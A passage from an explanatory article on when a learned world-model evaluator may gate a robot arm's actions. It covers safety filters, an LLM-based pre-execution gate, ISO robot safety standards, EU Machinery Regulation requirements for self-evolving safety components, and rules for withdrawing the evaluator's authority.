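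A team can reduce the demand by giving the evaluator less control. For example, it might raise the speed limit for the arc only from 0.34 to 0.38 m/s and keep a separate sensor that stops the arm 12 cm from the hand, whatever the evaluator predicts. The sensor would have to trigger early enough for the arm to stop before it reaches 10 cm, which is possible only if the arm approaches the hand slowly.

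### Should a world model enforce anything?

Ma and colleagues would not give a world model direct control over safety limits. In their proposal, the model reports likely consequences, its uncertainty and any assumptions it can't support. A separate safety filter then uses its own assumptions to accept, change or reject the action. Before relying on the model's output, the system checks whether the observations are fresh, the model applies to the situation, evidence supports the model's risk bounds, and the backup is still feasible.

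Their main reason is that better calibration can't make up for something the model leaves out. A world model that has never represented a glass breaking may be well calibrated about everything else and still give no warning that an action will break one. The argument is sound, but it comes from a position paper without experiments. It also applies to hand-written limits, which omit far more.

The case for letting a learned evaluator intervene is that it can prevent failures that a distance limit cannot. In tests on a bag of sweets, the latent safety filter from Nakamura and colleagues cut spills by more than half, while a distance limit would have prevented none. If the world model's predictions were only advisory, and the filter that enforced the limits checked only distances, correctly predicting a spill would not prevent it.

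Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, make a related objection to checking robot plans against formal constraints. They argue that such checks catch what an engineer thought of and are "structurally blind to everything else". Their own system, SafeGate, screens spoken or written commands before a robot plans anything, without simulating the action. A language model lists possible hazards, and the software matches each one to a human-written template that sets out conditions for preventing it. A fixed rule then authorises, rejects or defers the command. If a hazard matches no template, the rule defers the command until someone writes one.

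SafeGate lets a language model flag hazards that nobody programmed in advance, but leaves the decision to a rule that people can read. Obi and colleagues report that in tests on 230 commands, in simulated homes and on a real robot, it accepted far fewer defective commands and still accepted most harmless ones. Its weakness is that when the language model overlooks a hazard, no rule is triggered and the command goes through.

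The two positions are compatible for much of what a robot does. Ma and colleagues' filter could turn a predicted spill into an enforceable limit by blocking the action. The learned evaluator could then block actions, and the simple limits on speed and distance would still apply whatever it predicts.

They conflict when no simple limit exists. The arm's specification bars open cups for that reason. If the team now allows tea because the evaluator can refuse a dangerous pour, the evaluator has formally gained only the power to refuse. In practice, the arm may carry tea past a person only because the evaluator approves it, so the team needs the evidence for release. Ma and colleagues would presumably want an independent check, such as a lid or a tilt limit, which is the better choice where available.

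### What the standards for robots require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition, and it includes guidance, previously in a separate document, on robots that share a workspace with people. One method it covers, speed and separation monitoring, works much like the stopping-distance rule.

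For the reliability of such functions, engineers commonly use ISO 13849, which defines five performance levels by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | below 1 in 10,000 |
| b | below 1 in 100,000 |
| c | below 3 in 1,000,000 |
| d | below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | below 1 in 10,000,000 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d, as defined in ISO 13849. The failure probabilities that define these levels cover faults such as a stuck relay or a dead sensor. They don't cover errors from a bad simulator that the computer runs correctly. ISO 13849 also has requirements for developing and testing safety software, but a team could meet them all and still have a poor model of human hands.

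At 360 reaches an hour, the arm's specification allows one approach within 10 cm about every 28 hours, while level d allows one dangerous failure per million hours. These rates aren't directly comparable, because most approaches that close injure nobody. Still, the gap seems large enough to justify leaving the rated safety functions to pads, barriers and speed limits, and using the evaluator as an additional safeguard.

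### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. A summary by the European Parliament still has the original date of 14 January. Until the regulation applies, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories. A company that builds the arm for its own production line has to comply, even if it never sells one.

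Under the regulation, software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately. The strictest category, Part A of Annex I, includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such a system built in, so a manufacturer can't avoid the category by developing the evaluator itself. Products in Part A always need third-party testing, according to a British government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Devices that detect people, such as light barriers, are in Part B, where manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow a suitable harmonised standard.

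The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets the term as covering AI-based machine-safety systems, which would include a world model that stopped learning before it went on sale. A narrower reading would cover only software that keeps changing in use, and the regulation's references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" of behaviour give that reading some support. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer with a frozen world model would be unwise to count on being allowed to assess its own product.

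Several of the technical requirements bear directly on a gate:

- An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and may trigger protective movements where necessary.
- A power failure must not make the robot drop what it is holding.
- The machine must be able to log which versions of its safety software someone installed, and keep that log for five years after each upload.
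- A self-evolving system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and data on its safety decisions must remain available for a year.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings or rules where the change could create a hazard.

At two decisions a second, the evaluator produces 14.4 million verdicts to store over 250 eight-hour shifts. The ban on hazardous changes prevents an operator from loosening the threshold after too many needless stops. The ban also affects filters that adjust themselves. Cao and Bansal's filter shrinks its error radius after a run of good predictions, so a manufacturer would probably have to set a minimum radius and show that the robot is safe at that minimum.

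In July 2026 the European Union amended the regulation so that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

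*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. According to the British memorandum, relatively few machines are likely to qualify as high-risk for now. A Part A evaluator that protects people would be one of them, because it performs a safety function and needs third-party testing.

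### How the evaluator loses its authority

The team should write the withdrawal rules before it grants any power, because afterwards every withdrawal costs production time. For the arm, they might look like this:

| Trigger | Immediate effect | Condition for restoring the power |
|---|---|---|
| The camera calibration is more than two weeks old | The evaluator can only refuse | A new calibration |
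| Ten or more prediction warnings in an hour | The evaluator can only refuse | A known cause, and new tests of whatever it affects |
| One link's error exceeds its tolerance | The evaluator can only refuse | The same |
| The arm comes within 10 cm of a person on an approved reach | The arm stops, and the evaluator returns to shadow mode | An explanation, a repair and new unsafe cases |
| The software differs from the validated version | The gate accepts no approvals | The tests that the change calls for |

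The expiry date should be based on measured drift. If a fresh calibration leaves an error of 0.8 cm and the error grows by up to 0.3 cm a week, it can reach the 2 cm tolerance after four weeks. Setting the expiry at two weeks leaves room for a camera that drifts faster than those the team measured.

The limit on warnings depends on how many are normal. Suppose 1% of reaches trigger a harmless warning, an average of 3.6 an hour. If the warnings are independent, ten or more occur by chance in about 0.4% of hours, or roughly once in 31 shifts. Real warnings cluster, so false withdrawals will be more frequent. If they are too disruptive, the team should reduce harmless warnings before raising the limit.

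Large prediction errors can reveal a problem before the arm injures anyone or even breaches the 10 cm rule. If the simulator predicts a clearance of 18 cm and the arm clears the hand by 10.5 cm, nobody is in danger, but the errors have used up 7.5 cm of the 8 cm margin. The team should investigate that reach as it would an accident and add the recording to the replay set that every later version has to pass.

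Withdrawing the evaluator's authority to release actions makes the robot safer only if the old limits still work. If a company removed the light barrier when the evaluator took over, it can only stop the arm, which halts production and gives managers a strong reason to overrule the withdrawal. The barrier should therefore stay installed and tested. It also helps if the software withdraws the authority automatically but only a named person can restore it.

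The law is more lenient than these rules about changed software. The European Union requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. An update that the manufacturer planned before the sale doesn't qualify, but the original risk assessment has to cover it. Retraining the world model could therefore make all the test results out of date without counting as a substantial modification.

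If a product presents a risk, authorities can also require the manufacturer to correct it, take it off the market or recall it from users, even if the product meets every requirement in the regulation.
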